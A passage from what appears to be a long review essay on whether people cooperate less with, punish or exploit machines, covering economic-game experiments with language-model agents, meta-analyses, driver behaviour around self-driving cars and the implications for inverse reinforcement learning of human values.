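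Contributions in a mixed group still benefit the other people in it, but that may not be enough to explain the result. In the 2025 game, contributing a token costs the player 0.6 and gives each partner 0.4. In an all-human group, a player who cares about human partners but not machines would contribute if they valued a partner's money more than half as much as their own. The threshold rises to three quarters with one machine in the group and to one and a half with two, so the player would then have to value a stranger's money more than their own. On this account, contributions should have fallen noticeably in the mixed groups. Perhaps people follow the norm of the group they are in, and adding one or two machines does not change what kind of group it is.

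All these players had to infer the norm from numbers. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people could exchange messages with their partner before choosing, which gives norms another way to form.

### Punishing a machine without feeling guilty towards one

People are also willing to spend their own money to punish machines. In experiments by Eng and Yam (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*), more than 6,000 participants became as angry at unfair algorithms as at unfair humans and retaliated against them as often, according to Dolan (2026, *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*).

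People can pay to punish machines and still feel little guilt about exploiting them, because guilt and punishment depend on different judgments. Guilt concerns harm to a victim, who has to be able to suffer or at least lose something. Punishment concerns responsibility for a wrong, which requires some ability to plan and act. Since people credit machines with some agency and almost no experience, they can regard the same machine as a possible wrongdoer but hardly as a possible victim.

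In a game studied by Makovi and colleagues in 2023, Punishers were much less likely to act when a person kept money from a bot than when a person kept it from another human (27 against 48 percent). When a bot kept money from a person, they were almost as likely to act as when a human did (42 against 48 percent, not a statistically significant difference). Because the victim in that case was human, Punishers could act on the person's behalf without caring what happened to the bot.

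Punishers also had a reason to punish selfish bots, because doing so earned them nearly as much trust from other people as punishing selfish humans did. Punishing a human for being selfish towards a bot earned almost none. When Trustors said what Punishers should do, they endorsed punishment most often when the selfish Helper was a bot. People seem to enforce the norm of sharing more strongly when a machine breaks it than when a machine is the victim.

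In the 2003 ultimatum game, by contrast, people punished a computer less than they punished humans. Views of what machines can do have changed since then, but the games also differ, so we can't safely conclude that people have simply become more vengeful.

It is less clear what people gain from punishing a machine. In one of Eng and Yam's studies, participants felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Later studies replicated only some of the findings. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants wanted to punish AI and robots for legal offences even though they thought punishment would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution. They were also unwilling to let machines own the assets needed to pay a fine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) treats the public's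 desire to punish AI as a source of open questions, which seems right given these results.

According to Dolan, people felt more strongly that justice had been done when a punished machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers. The promise could satisfy someone who punishes to change behaviour, but sounding hurt matters only to someone who wants the wrongdoer to feel the punishment. Signs of hurt might also make people feel guiltier about exploiting a machine, much as participants gave more to robots described as able to feel pain. But if the machine feels nothing, a designer who used these signs would be misleading people into thinking they had hurt it.

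## Partners that can talk: experiments with language models, 2024 to 2026

In most of the experiments described so far, the machine partner was silent, and people had to guess its next move from a label or its past moves. In 2018, the program S# used pre-set messages that doubled cooperation, but its partners did not know it was a program. Language models can converse freely, and researchers have since tested whether this makes people cooperate as much with a machine as with a human when they know which one they are talking to.

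### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play the Prisoner's Dilemma. A journal published the study in April 2026 as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Each student played ten rounds and knew they would have a new partner each time. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages. Half of the students knew from the start whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that they might meet either.

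Each machine ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had one of three personas. Cooperative agents were instructed to maximise both players' payoffs, and selfish agents to maximise only their own. Fair agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff but also to care about fairness, putting their own interests somewhat ahead of their partner's. The instructions did not specify which move an agent should choose or whether it should keep its word.

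Mutual cooperation paid each player 70 points and mutual defection 40, while a lone defector got 80 and left the partner with 10. Exploiting a cooperator therefore brought only 10 extra points, worth 0.6 yuan, and took 60 from the partner. For a player who gives the partner's points a weight of *w*, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 70 + 70*w* and exploiting one is worth 80 + 10*w*, so the player cooperates when *w* is above 1/6, compared with 3/7 in the 2021 experiments. If the partner is sure to defect, *w* must be above 3/4. Fear of defection should therefore matter a lot in this game, and the temptation to exploit should be weak.

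Among the students who knew what kind of partner they had, cooperation with fair agents did not differ significantly from cooperation between humans, but cooperation with the other agents was clearly lower. Based on the reported effect sizes, cooperation was lower than between humans by roughly 3 percentage points with fair agents, 16 with cooperative ones and 30 with selfish ones. With 144 students in each group, the result for fair agents is compatible with anything from about 10 points less cooperation to 4 points more.

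Trained annotators read all the messages and recorded whether each pair had agreed to cooperate. The table shows how often the players agreed and how often each side then defected anyway.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the partner broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 88% | 57% | 10% |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 68% | 0% |
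| Selfish agent | 80% | 79% | 72% |

(The first figure for humans may be too low, since the effect size reported with it implies about 80 percent.)

People broke significantly more of their agreements with fair agents than with one another. Overall cooperation rates were still close, partly because people reached more agreements with fair agents. People also acted less on their beliefs about what others did when their partner was a fair agent. Among students who guessed that others cooperated 40 to 60 percent of the time, those with human partners cooperated more than those with any kind of agent.

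Mistrust can hardly explain why students broke two thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agents to gain 10 points. These agents never broke an agreement, and students rated their trustworthiness at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for humans. But students thought the cooperative agents were less intelligent than fair agents or humans. In the games with agents, cooperation was more closely related to how intelligent the agents seemed than to how trustworthy.

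The success of the fair agents is less certain than it looks, because Wang and colleagues tested the groups in different places. In the informed half of the study, everyone who met fair agents was in Xi'an in March 2024, and everyone else was in Kunming in April or May. Students in Xi'an may have been more or less cooperative to begin with. The comparison between cooperative agents and humans avoids this problem, since both groups were in Kunming. In the uninformed half, the students who met fair agents and those who met humans were all in Xi'an, and again they cooperated about equally. These students could tell, on average, which kind of partner they had met, so the result is close to a second test with known partners. But neither half compared fair and cooperative agents within the same city, so the difference between those two is the study's least certain finding.

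### Do broken promises help?

Fair agents broke about one agreement in ten. When the researchers pooled all the agents, they found that students cooperated slightly more as their agents went from breaking no agreements to breaking a few, and then less as the agents broke more. The published coefficients put the peak at about 18 percent of agreements broken and the low point at about 90 percent. The data do not support the conclusion that machines should occasionally break agreements, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes its findings as correlational.

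The curve combines three kinds of agent that differed in much more than how often they broke promises. Cooperative agents never broke one, so they are all at the left end, along with the fair agents that happened to keep theirs. Most agents in the next stretch are fair, and most at the right end are selfish. The curve may rise at the left only because students responded to something else about fair agents, such as what they wrote. The rise may also reflect the difference between Xi'an and Kunming.

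The students' behaviour could also have influenced the agents. Each agent reviewed the messages and its earlier results before choosing, and the annotators attributed fair agents' broken agreements mainly to fear of exploitation or an unequal outcome. A student who sounded evasive may therefore have provoked a defection. This would make cooperation look lower where agents broke promises, which would distort the curve but can't explain the rise.

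It is also hard to see how a broken promise would make anyone more cooperative in this game. Both players chose at the same time and never met again, so a student learned of a betrayal only after choosing and could respond only to a different agent. If anything, the experience should have made the student warier, and wariness matters with these payoffs. Perhaps an agent that sometimes refuses to cooperate seems harder to exploit. Agents that broke more promises did seem more intelligent to students, but the correlation was only 0.11.

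Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents do well because they behave like people, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. To test whether breaking promises itself affects cooperation, researchers could give every agent the same persona and message style, then randomly assign each one to break 0, 10 or 30 percent of its agreements. If students still cooperated most with the agents that broke 10 percent, that would be much stronger evidence that occasional betrayal increases cooperation.

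### One conversation before a longer game

The economists Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos gave people more time with each partner. In the October 2026 version of *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 participants at two British universities played seven matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the same partner throughout each match. After every round, the match had an 80 percent chance of continuing, so matches lasted five rounds on average. The partner was either another participant or the language model GPT-5.2, and everyone knew which. The AI began each match with no memory of the previous ones.

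| Partner | Free chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round of each match | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation at the start of a match raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The increase appeared in the first round and persisted as participants gained experience. It came from the human participants, because the AI opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of matches whether or not it could chat.

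When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). In the last three matches the gap was 3 points and could easily have been chance. There was no sign that people cooperated less with the AI once they could talk.

This does not show that talking removed a gap between cooperation with humans and with machines, because no humans played each other without chat. We therefore don't know whether people would have cooperated more than 49 percent of the time with a silent human. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, humans playing each other without chat cooperated only 26 percent of the time, but random errors sometimes reversed their moves, which made cooperating riskier.

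Another problem is that the two groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while the other two were in Birmingham because Anwar and Georgalos had run out of volunteers in Lancaster. Differences between the two sets of British students could explain an 8-point gap, but probably not a 35-point one. Human pairs also had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while those who talked to the AI, whose replies took longer to arrive, had 120.

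### Reciprocating with people, forgiving the AI

People can cooperate equally often while following different rules, so Anwar and Georgalos also estimated the strategies behind the choices. They started with six strategies, each prescribing a move after any history of play. They assumed that every participant followed one of the six, apart from occasional slips, and found the mix of strategies that made the recorded moves most likely.

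| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

With chat before every round, people's most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally with the AI but play tit-for-tat with a human. Taken at face value, this means people would retaliate against a human who defected but not against the AI.

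The estimated percentages are less certain than they look, because a player who always cooperates and one who plays tit-for-tat make the same moves until someone defects. In games with the AI and chat every round, only 16 percent of rounds came after a defection, compared with 29 percent between humans. The difference in unconditional cooperation may be due to chance (*p* = 0.062), but the evidence for a difference in tit-for-tat is stronger (*p* = 0.001).

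When cooperation with the AI broke down in this group, the participant had defected first in 95 percent of cases. The AI rarely defected against someone who had been cooperating, so there is little evidence on whether people's cooperation with it is really unconditional. If a participant defects once, the AI defects in reply, and the participant immediately returns to cooperating, the method would classify this as unconditional cooperation with one mistake. The participant could just as well have defected deliberately to see if it would pay off, then reconsidered.

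*Playing Against the Machine* concludes that participants almost always keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only half of their threats to punish. This finding is mostly about GPT-5.2, because the figures pool participants' messages with the AI's, and the AI wrote nearly all of the relevant ones. In the group with one chat per match, participants made only about 23 of the 441 statements that promised cooperation in return for cooperation. GPT-5.2 kept its promises but often did not punish a defection after threatening to.

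People wrote little in comparison. The median message between humans was two words long, and only 3 percent of their messages included any rule for the match. Participants discussed payoffs more often with the AI than with each other, though they may have picked up the AI's way of talking.

### Why steady cooperation worked in one experiment and failed in the other

GPT-5.2 cooperated reliably, and people who could talk to it cooperated in about five rounds out of six. People took advantage of the cooperative agents in China, even though those agents were more reliable. The most obvious difference between the two cases is how much a player could gain by acting selfishly.

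In the British experiment, each player earned 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. After each round there was a 0.8 chance of another. Against a partner that answers defection with defection, a player who always cooperates can therefore expect 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points in a match. A player who always defects gets 37 points once and 17 in each later round, for an expected total of 37 + 0.8 × 17/(1 − 0.8) = 105, so even a selfish player should cooperate with such a partner. In the Chinese experiment, each partner stayed for only one round, so a selfish player always earned more by defecting.

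GPT-5.2 also retaliated, unlike the cooperative agents. It rarely defected first, but without chat it nearly always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. The cooperative agents kept cooperating whatever had happened in earlier rounds, and they met each student only once, so they had no chance to retaliate.

People cooperated with the silent version of GPT-5.2 only half the time, even though it retaliated too. If a player thinks the partner will either defect in every round or cooperate until the player defects, then with these payoffs cooperating is the better choice when the chance of the second is above 27 percent. Many participants seem to have thought the chance was lower, or did not reason this way. They did learn something from experience, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three matches to 52 percent in the last three.

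People who could talk with the AI got that information without first losing points. When GPT-5.2 stated a rule for the match, it was almost always some form of "I'll cooperate as long as you do", and it then followed that rule. The study did not record how much cooperation people expected, so their beliefs about the silent AI are unknown. Some of those who defected may have feared that the AI would defect, and others may have hoped it would put up with being exploited.

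Talk may raise cooperation in ways other than announcing a threat. People cooperated a good deal with fair agents in single rounds, and Anwar and Georgalos cite Niszczota and colleagues (2025), who found that communication raised cooperation with language models in one-shot games. The two main experiments also differed in country, payoffs, model and length of conversation, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would put an agent that never retaliates into the British game, with chat. If people exploited it as they exploited the cooperative agents in China, that would show that retaliation protected GPT-5.2.

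The 85 percent figure is limited evidence of people's concern for machines, because in a repeated game with a partner that retaliates, a purely selfish person and a considerate one make the same choice. The Chinese experiment better shows how people treat a talking machine when only their conscience restrains them. Its participants broke more than half of their agreements even with the agents they treated best.

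### When a person lets AI decide, or may ask it for advice

In the 2025 experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, players cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and trusted less in the trust game when ChatGPT chose on behalf of a real person. The experiments had 3,552 participants, including the people who later judged the decisions.

Two other games suggest that people were unsure what ChatGPT would do. In the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, cooperation fell from 76 to 70 percent when the partner was ChatGPT. Karpus and colleagues had found a drop of the same size in 2021, but with about 200 players it was not statistically significant. In the other game, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if their choices matched. The share choosing the most popular planet fell from 69 to 60 percent with ChatGPT. Choosing a planet does not involve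 generosity, so the most likely reason for the drop is that people found ChatGPT harder to predict.

Participants' expectations of ChatGPT were right for the planet game, where it rarely made the popular choice, but wrong for the other games. The January 2023 version that Dvorak and colleagues used always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so average earnings in those two games were higher with ChatGPT involved than without it, despite people's reluctance to cooperate with it. Participants received no feedback between games, so they could not correct their expectations.

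Many of the same people let ChatGPT decide for them. Participants handed over 38 percent of their decisions when the other player would know and 41 percent when the other player would not. More than half let it decide whether to trust the other player. Others treated ChatGPT no better when its choices were adjusted to fit its user's answers to seven personality questions. When participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate.

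Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, found a different response to uncertainty. Their 241 participants, from the University of Bonn's subject pool, played two games in groups of four and made all the final decisions themselves. The main comparison covers 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. Half knew that the ban applied to their whole group, and the other half knew that some members might be allowed to consult AI.

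In a public goods game, the possibility of others consulting AI lowered the average contribution by 22 percent, from 9.53 to 7.39 of 20 tokens. The statistical evidence is modest, because the *p* value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

In the second game, the weakest-link game, each of four players decides how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project. Players keep one coin for every hour they hold back and receive 1.6 coins for every hour put in by the lowest contributor. If all four put in everything, each earns 32 coins, compared with 20 if nobody puts in anything. A player who puts in all 20 hours while someone else puts in none gets nothing. Players do best by matching the lowest contribution they expect from the others, so nobody gains by free riding. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that people would put in more hours if others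 might use AI, because AI could help everyone see the best outcome. Instead, the average fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours.

In the weakest-link game, participants expected 9.41 hours from the others instead of 11.38, which accounts for most of the drop. Expectations explain less in the public goods game. Contributions fell by about two tokens, but participants expected others to give only half a token less, a difference that could be chance. Their estimate of how much others considered appropriate fell clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. Most people in both conditions still gave more when others gave more, but those whose partners might use AI increased their contributions less.

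It is unclear why the mere possibility of AI lowered cooperation in Bonn but not in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. The Bonn study is much smaller, so chance may partly explain the difference. Its rules were also less fair, because participants had to do without AI while others in their group might have it, whereas everyone in the earlier experiment could delegate to ChatGPT at some point. The Bonn participants may have resented this, or assumed that people with an AI adviser would outsmart them. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a related study by Shen and colleagues (2025), in which players without AI help saw partners who had it as colder and more competitive, though overall cooperation did not change significantly.

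Whether participants in Bonn were right to expect less from others depends on which AI the others would have asked. The researchers gave each game to two chatbots 100 times per chatbot. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times, and Gemini recommended full effort 95 times.

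## Pooled results from the laboratory and the road, 2025 and 2026

In single experiments, the gap between human and machine partners has ranged from zero to the 41 points of the 2021 Trust game. Meta-analyses average the results of many studies, giving more weight to more precise ones, so they give a better estimate of the usual gap. One from 2025 covers mostly laboratory and online studies, and one from 2026 covers driving.

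*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared a human partner with a machine that had the same role and did the task equally well, so the two differed only in identity and sometimes in voice or appearance. Many of the studies involved tutoring, customer service or physical coordination rather than money. Zhou and colleagues sorted people's responses into 23 categories and calculated a separate average for each.

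They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number in the table means people showed less of the behaviour with machines.

| Category | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
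| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Behavioural trust, such as taking a risk on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that a random person with a human partner will be more generous than a random person with a machine partner about 68 percent of the time. For a *g* of −0.09, the figure is 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the type of partner made no difference.

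### Trusting machines as much, giving them less

The first three rows fit the 2021 Trust game well, where people trusted machines as readily as humans but shared much less with them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give machines as much instrumental value as humans but less intrinsic value, meaning that they treat a machine as a useful partner but care less about how it fares.

The average for trust is less informative than it looks, because results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. Some studies probably found less trust in machines than in people, and others more. In experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, people trusted ChatGPT less than a person, so people won't necessarily trust a particular machine as much as they trust each other.

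The fourth row matters most for the machine penalty, and it depends on how Zhou and colleagues classified the games. They counted sharing in the dictator game as prosocial behaviour. Strategic behaviour covers choices in games where each player's result depends on what the other does, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The large pooled difference is therefore mainly evidence that people are less generous to machines when the machine has no move to make. Strategic behaviour is the closest category to cooperation in social dilemmas, and the difference there was small and not statistically significant.

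The pooled effect is small. In a game where 49 percent of people cooperate with a human, as in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, a *g* of −0.09 is a drop of about four percentage points, and −0.18 is a drop of about eight. The 13-point drop found in 2021 corresponds to a *g* of roughly −0.3, and the gap in the second role of the Trust game to roughly −1. The 2021 effects were therefore much larger than the average for strategic games.

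That average may understate the machine penalty, because the category mixes different kinds of games. People who care less about a machine than about a person may defect against it, which leaves it with less money, or accept its low ultimatum offer, which leaves it with more. Averaging these results can hide the fact that they care less. The meta-analysis also includes de Melo and Terada's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which counts as two studies because it had American and Japanese samples. Its tit-for-tat script gave people a selfish reason to cooperate with both humans and machines.

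Zhou and colleagues call the evidence that strategic behaviour does not differ "substantial" because the data are about four times as likely under their hypothesis of no difference as under their hypothesis of some difference. But their hypothesis of some difference assigns a 50% probability to a *g* larger than 0.7 in either direction. The data fit that hypothesis badly and would fit a small penalty much better.

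### How solid the large effects are

The nine studies of prosocial behaviour agreed fairly well with one another, and the confidence interval is far from zero, so people in these studies were almost certainly less generous to machines. The size of the difference is less certain. Zhou and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed work, and striking differences are easier to publish, which can inflate an average. They found little sign of this bias in the categories they tested, but they tested only those with at least ten studies, which excluded prosocial behaviour and moral engagement.

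They also did not record who received the machine's earnings. Most experimenters don't tell participants this, and von Schenk and colleagues found that people are less generous when they aren't told. The pooled difference in generosity may therefore largely reflect how people treat machines whose earnings seem to go to nobody.

The meta-analysis gives only limited support to the idea that people see no sacrifice in a machine's cooperation. On average, people saw machines as much less capable of intentional action than humans (−0.71), but the gap was largest in face-to-face studies. When people dealt with their partner through a computer, as they do in most economic games, the gap was −0.37 and not statistically significant. People also held machines less responsible for outcomes, mainly in studies that asked them to imagine an interaction rather than have one.

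Nearly all of this evidence comes from before people were used to capable language models. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a hidden human operator. Most studies covered a single encounter, so they provide little evidence about how people treat a machine they deal with every day.

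### Drivers and self-driving cars

Traffic is one of the few places outside the laboratory where strangers already deal with machines regularly. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026), a meta-analysis from City University of Hong Kong, combined 27 samples from 24 articles, with 5,778 participants. People drove less cooperatively around autonomous vehicles than around human-driven ones (*g* = −0.19, confidence interval −0.31 to −0.07).

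More recent studies found more cooperation. None of the other characteristics tested, including how researchers collected their data, made a significant difference. Drivers may be getting used to self-driving cars, the cars may be getting better at fitting into traffic, or early studies may have overstated the problem.

The difference on the road is much smaller than the difference in generosity, but it is compatible with the one for strategic games. The small difference on the road has several plausible reasons. The car may be carrying a passenger, so there is often a human victim. A driver who misjudges the manoeuvre can also get hurt, and most encounters in traffic involve little conflict of interest.

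Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, tried to measure how often such conflicts arise. They took 7,636 lane changes from recordings made by the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. They classed each car's behaviour as cooperative or defecting, using measures such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the car crossed the line, and estimated payoffs from the traffic conditions just before each lane change. By this method, only about 4 percent of lane changes were social dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and about 11 percent for the driver behind. Most of these resembled the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The percentages are rough because, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, the labels are open to interpretation and the recordings contain inaccuracies. But if they are even approximately right,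 economic games concentrate on a kind of situation that drivers meet only occasionally.

### A car with a sign on it

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on public roads that tested the effect of labelling a car as self-driving. In 2019 the researchers drove a Cadillac around a loop of highways in Maryland. The car looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had "self-driving" written on its sides and rear, a pod of equipment on the roof, and an illuminated sign reading either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". A researcher sat in the driver's seat throughout, either driving by hand or letting a driver-assistance system steer at the speed limit. Like the 2019 bot experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, this design separates the effect of the label from the effect of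 behaviour.

Other drivers did not clearly take advantage of the research car when it had signs. Jenness and colleagues defined a cut-in as a vehicle entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the car. Of the vehicles that entered the lane, 13.5 percent cut in when the car had signs, compared with 11.8 percent when it had none. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about two percentage points fewer cut-ins with signs to five points more. Tailgating was also about equally common with and without signs.

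If anything, other drivers were wary of the car. Among those passing on the left, 4.8 percent moved a lane further away when it had signs, compared with 2.5 percent when it had none. Drivers also tailgated the car less when its sign read "Automation ON" (9.8 percent) than when it read "Automation OFF" (14.1 percent). The car looked equally strange in both of these cases, which makes the comparison useful, but it is one of many the researchers made.

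The results are hard to apply to current traffic because the labelled car was a novelty. Nobody was testing self-driving cars in the area at the time. About 30 percent of passing drivers stared at the labelled car for more than two seconds, compared with 3 percent for the unlabelled one, and people in 28 vehicles seemed to be photographing or filming the labelled car. Drivers who have never encountered a self-driving car have no reason to expect it to give way, and so no obvious opportunity to exploit it.

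### Shorter gaps in front of Waymo's cars

Drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have had more practice with self-driving cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cases of human drivers cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of them cutting in front of another human driver. They used the same collection of Waymo recordings as Chung and colleagues.

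The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver. The difference was about the same among cars travelling at similar speeds. The standardised difference was 0.22, close to the pooled result for driving. However, only 9 percent of the gaps in front of a Waymo were under five metres, compared with 14 percent in front of human drivers.

These drivers were not in an experiment, so they had no experimenter to impress, and their choices affected their time and safety rather than a few cents. But nobody asked them what they expected the other car to do. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Some drivers may deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a person, because they know the Waymo will yield. Others may have learned that it brakes reliably, so a shorter gap seems no more dangerous. The second group would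 be judging risk accurately and need not care less about the machine or its passenger.

The typical car cutting in front of a Waymo was going 6.9 kilometres an hour faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 for cars cutting in front of human drivers. The researchers take this as support for deliberate exploitation, but a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, which makes a short gap less of an imposition. They counted only 61 of the 706 cases in which the gap was closing at the moment of entry.

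The measurements may also be less accurate for gaps between human drivers. A Waymo's sensors measure the distance to a car directly in front of it, but must estimate the distance between two other cars that may be 75 metres away. Errors in those estimates would spread out the recorded gaps between human drivers and could make very short ones look more common than they are, but would not easily explain the difference in the medians. The data also do not show whether drivers cut in front of a Waymo more often than in front of other cars, because each recording contains one Waymo and many other vehicles.

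Perhaps the most important confound is that the comparison is between a consistently careful robot and the average human driver. In the driving game from *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (2024), people defected more against cars that drove conservatively than against cars that drove aggressively. Driving style mattered most when the other car was autonomous and when the situation resembled Chicken. But only participants who were moderate drivers themselves defected more against cars because they were autonomous. Waymos' cautious driving may therefore explain some of the shorter gaps in front of them, and a timid human driver might get the same treatment.

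Other field experiments suggest that labeling a car as autonomous also affects how people drive around it. According to Chung and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that people followed an autonomous car differently only when they could see that it was one. Wen and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to Waymo recordings and inferred different reward functions for drivers following a Waymo and drivers following a human. A system that learned drivers' preferences only from traffic without autonomous cars would miss this difference.

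### More assertive cars

Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis by Millard-Ball, which predicts that if a driverless car always gives way, other road users will take every gap it leaves them. In interviews, however, residents of US cities with driverless cars most often described being careful around them, letting them pass, or waving and gawking, though some road users cut the cars off or crossed recklessly in front of them.

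Waymo has made its cars less deferential. In WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he was past its front. David Margines, another product director at Waymo, justified the change in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) by saying that assertive drivers are more predictable.

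Both reasons concern the flow of traffic, so neither statement is evidence that people were exploiting the cars. They don't rule it out either, because a car that others keep cutting off will also be slow and hold up the traffic behind it. If assertive driving does lead people to cut in less, they won't necessarily have become more considerate, because a selfish player in Chicken also gives way to anyone who seems likely to keep going.

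## Learning values from behaviour that depends on the partner, 2016 to 2026

If people treat humans and machines differently, the values that inverse reinforcement learning infers from their behaviour depend on which they were dealing with. A system trained only on dealings between people may overestimate how kindly people treat machines, and one trained only on dealings with machines may infer that people care little about others.

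### One fixed set of values

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described value learning as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows *θ*, a parameter that represents their values, while the robot starts with only a range of possibilities for it. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on *θ*. In one example, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It should make only paperclips if *θ* is above 5/9, only staples if *θ* is below 4/9, and 50 of each otherwise. It can estimate *θ* by watching what the human makes first.

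In the model, the human's values stay the same throughout the game. That is reasonable for office supplies, since someone who prefers paperclips presumably does so whoever their partner is. But the weight a person gives to another party's payoff may depend on who that party is. The model can allow for this because *θ* can include one weight for humans and another for machines, though the designer has to think of including both.

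Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also criticised ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that people act as if no robot existed. They were thinking of people who want to teach the robot. The machine penalty is another reason to doubt the assumption, because it appears even when nobody is trying to teach.

Nobody can exploit the robot in the 2016 game, because its payoff is the human's reward. Exploitation becomes possible when a robot works for one person and deals with another, or serves several people whose interests conflict.

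### How a wrong model leads to wrong values

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a system with a wrong model of how people act will draw wrong conclusions about what people value. The model may be wrong about what a person was able to do, what they knew, or what they were planning. Suppose someone walks to a café for a drink, not knowing that it has closed. A system that assumes they knew will wrongly infer that they wanted a walk.

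In another example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. After six days, a system that assumes people act rationally, apart from random slips, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Given the same data, a system that also allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present never assigns this a high probability.

Checking predictions does not always reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. The problem is worse when the records show people dealing only with one another, because a model with a single weight for all partners then fits exactly as well as one with separate weights for humans and machines.

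### A worked example from the Trust game

The following calculation illustrates the point with numbers from the 2021 Trust game and is not an analysis by Karpus and colleagues. As before, *w* is the weight player two gives to the partner's points. Sharing is worth 70 + 70*w* to player two and taking everything is worth 100, so sharing is worth 70*w* − 30 more.

People do not always choose the option they value more, so methods for learning values usually assume that they choose it more often. A common version of this assumption gives

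probability of sharing = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(70*w* − 30))).

Here *b* measures how closely choices follow values and is unrelated to the guilt weight used earlier. If *b* is zero, the player chooses at random. If *b* is 0.05 and one option is worth 20 points more than the other, the player is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the more valuable one.

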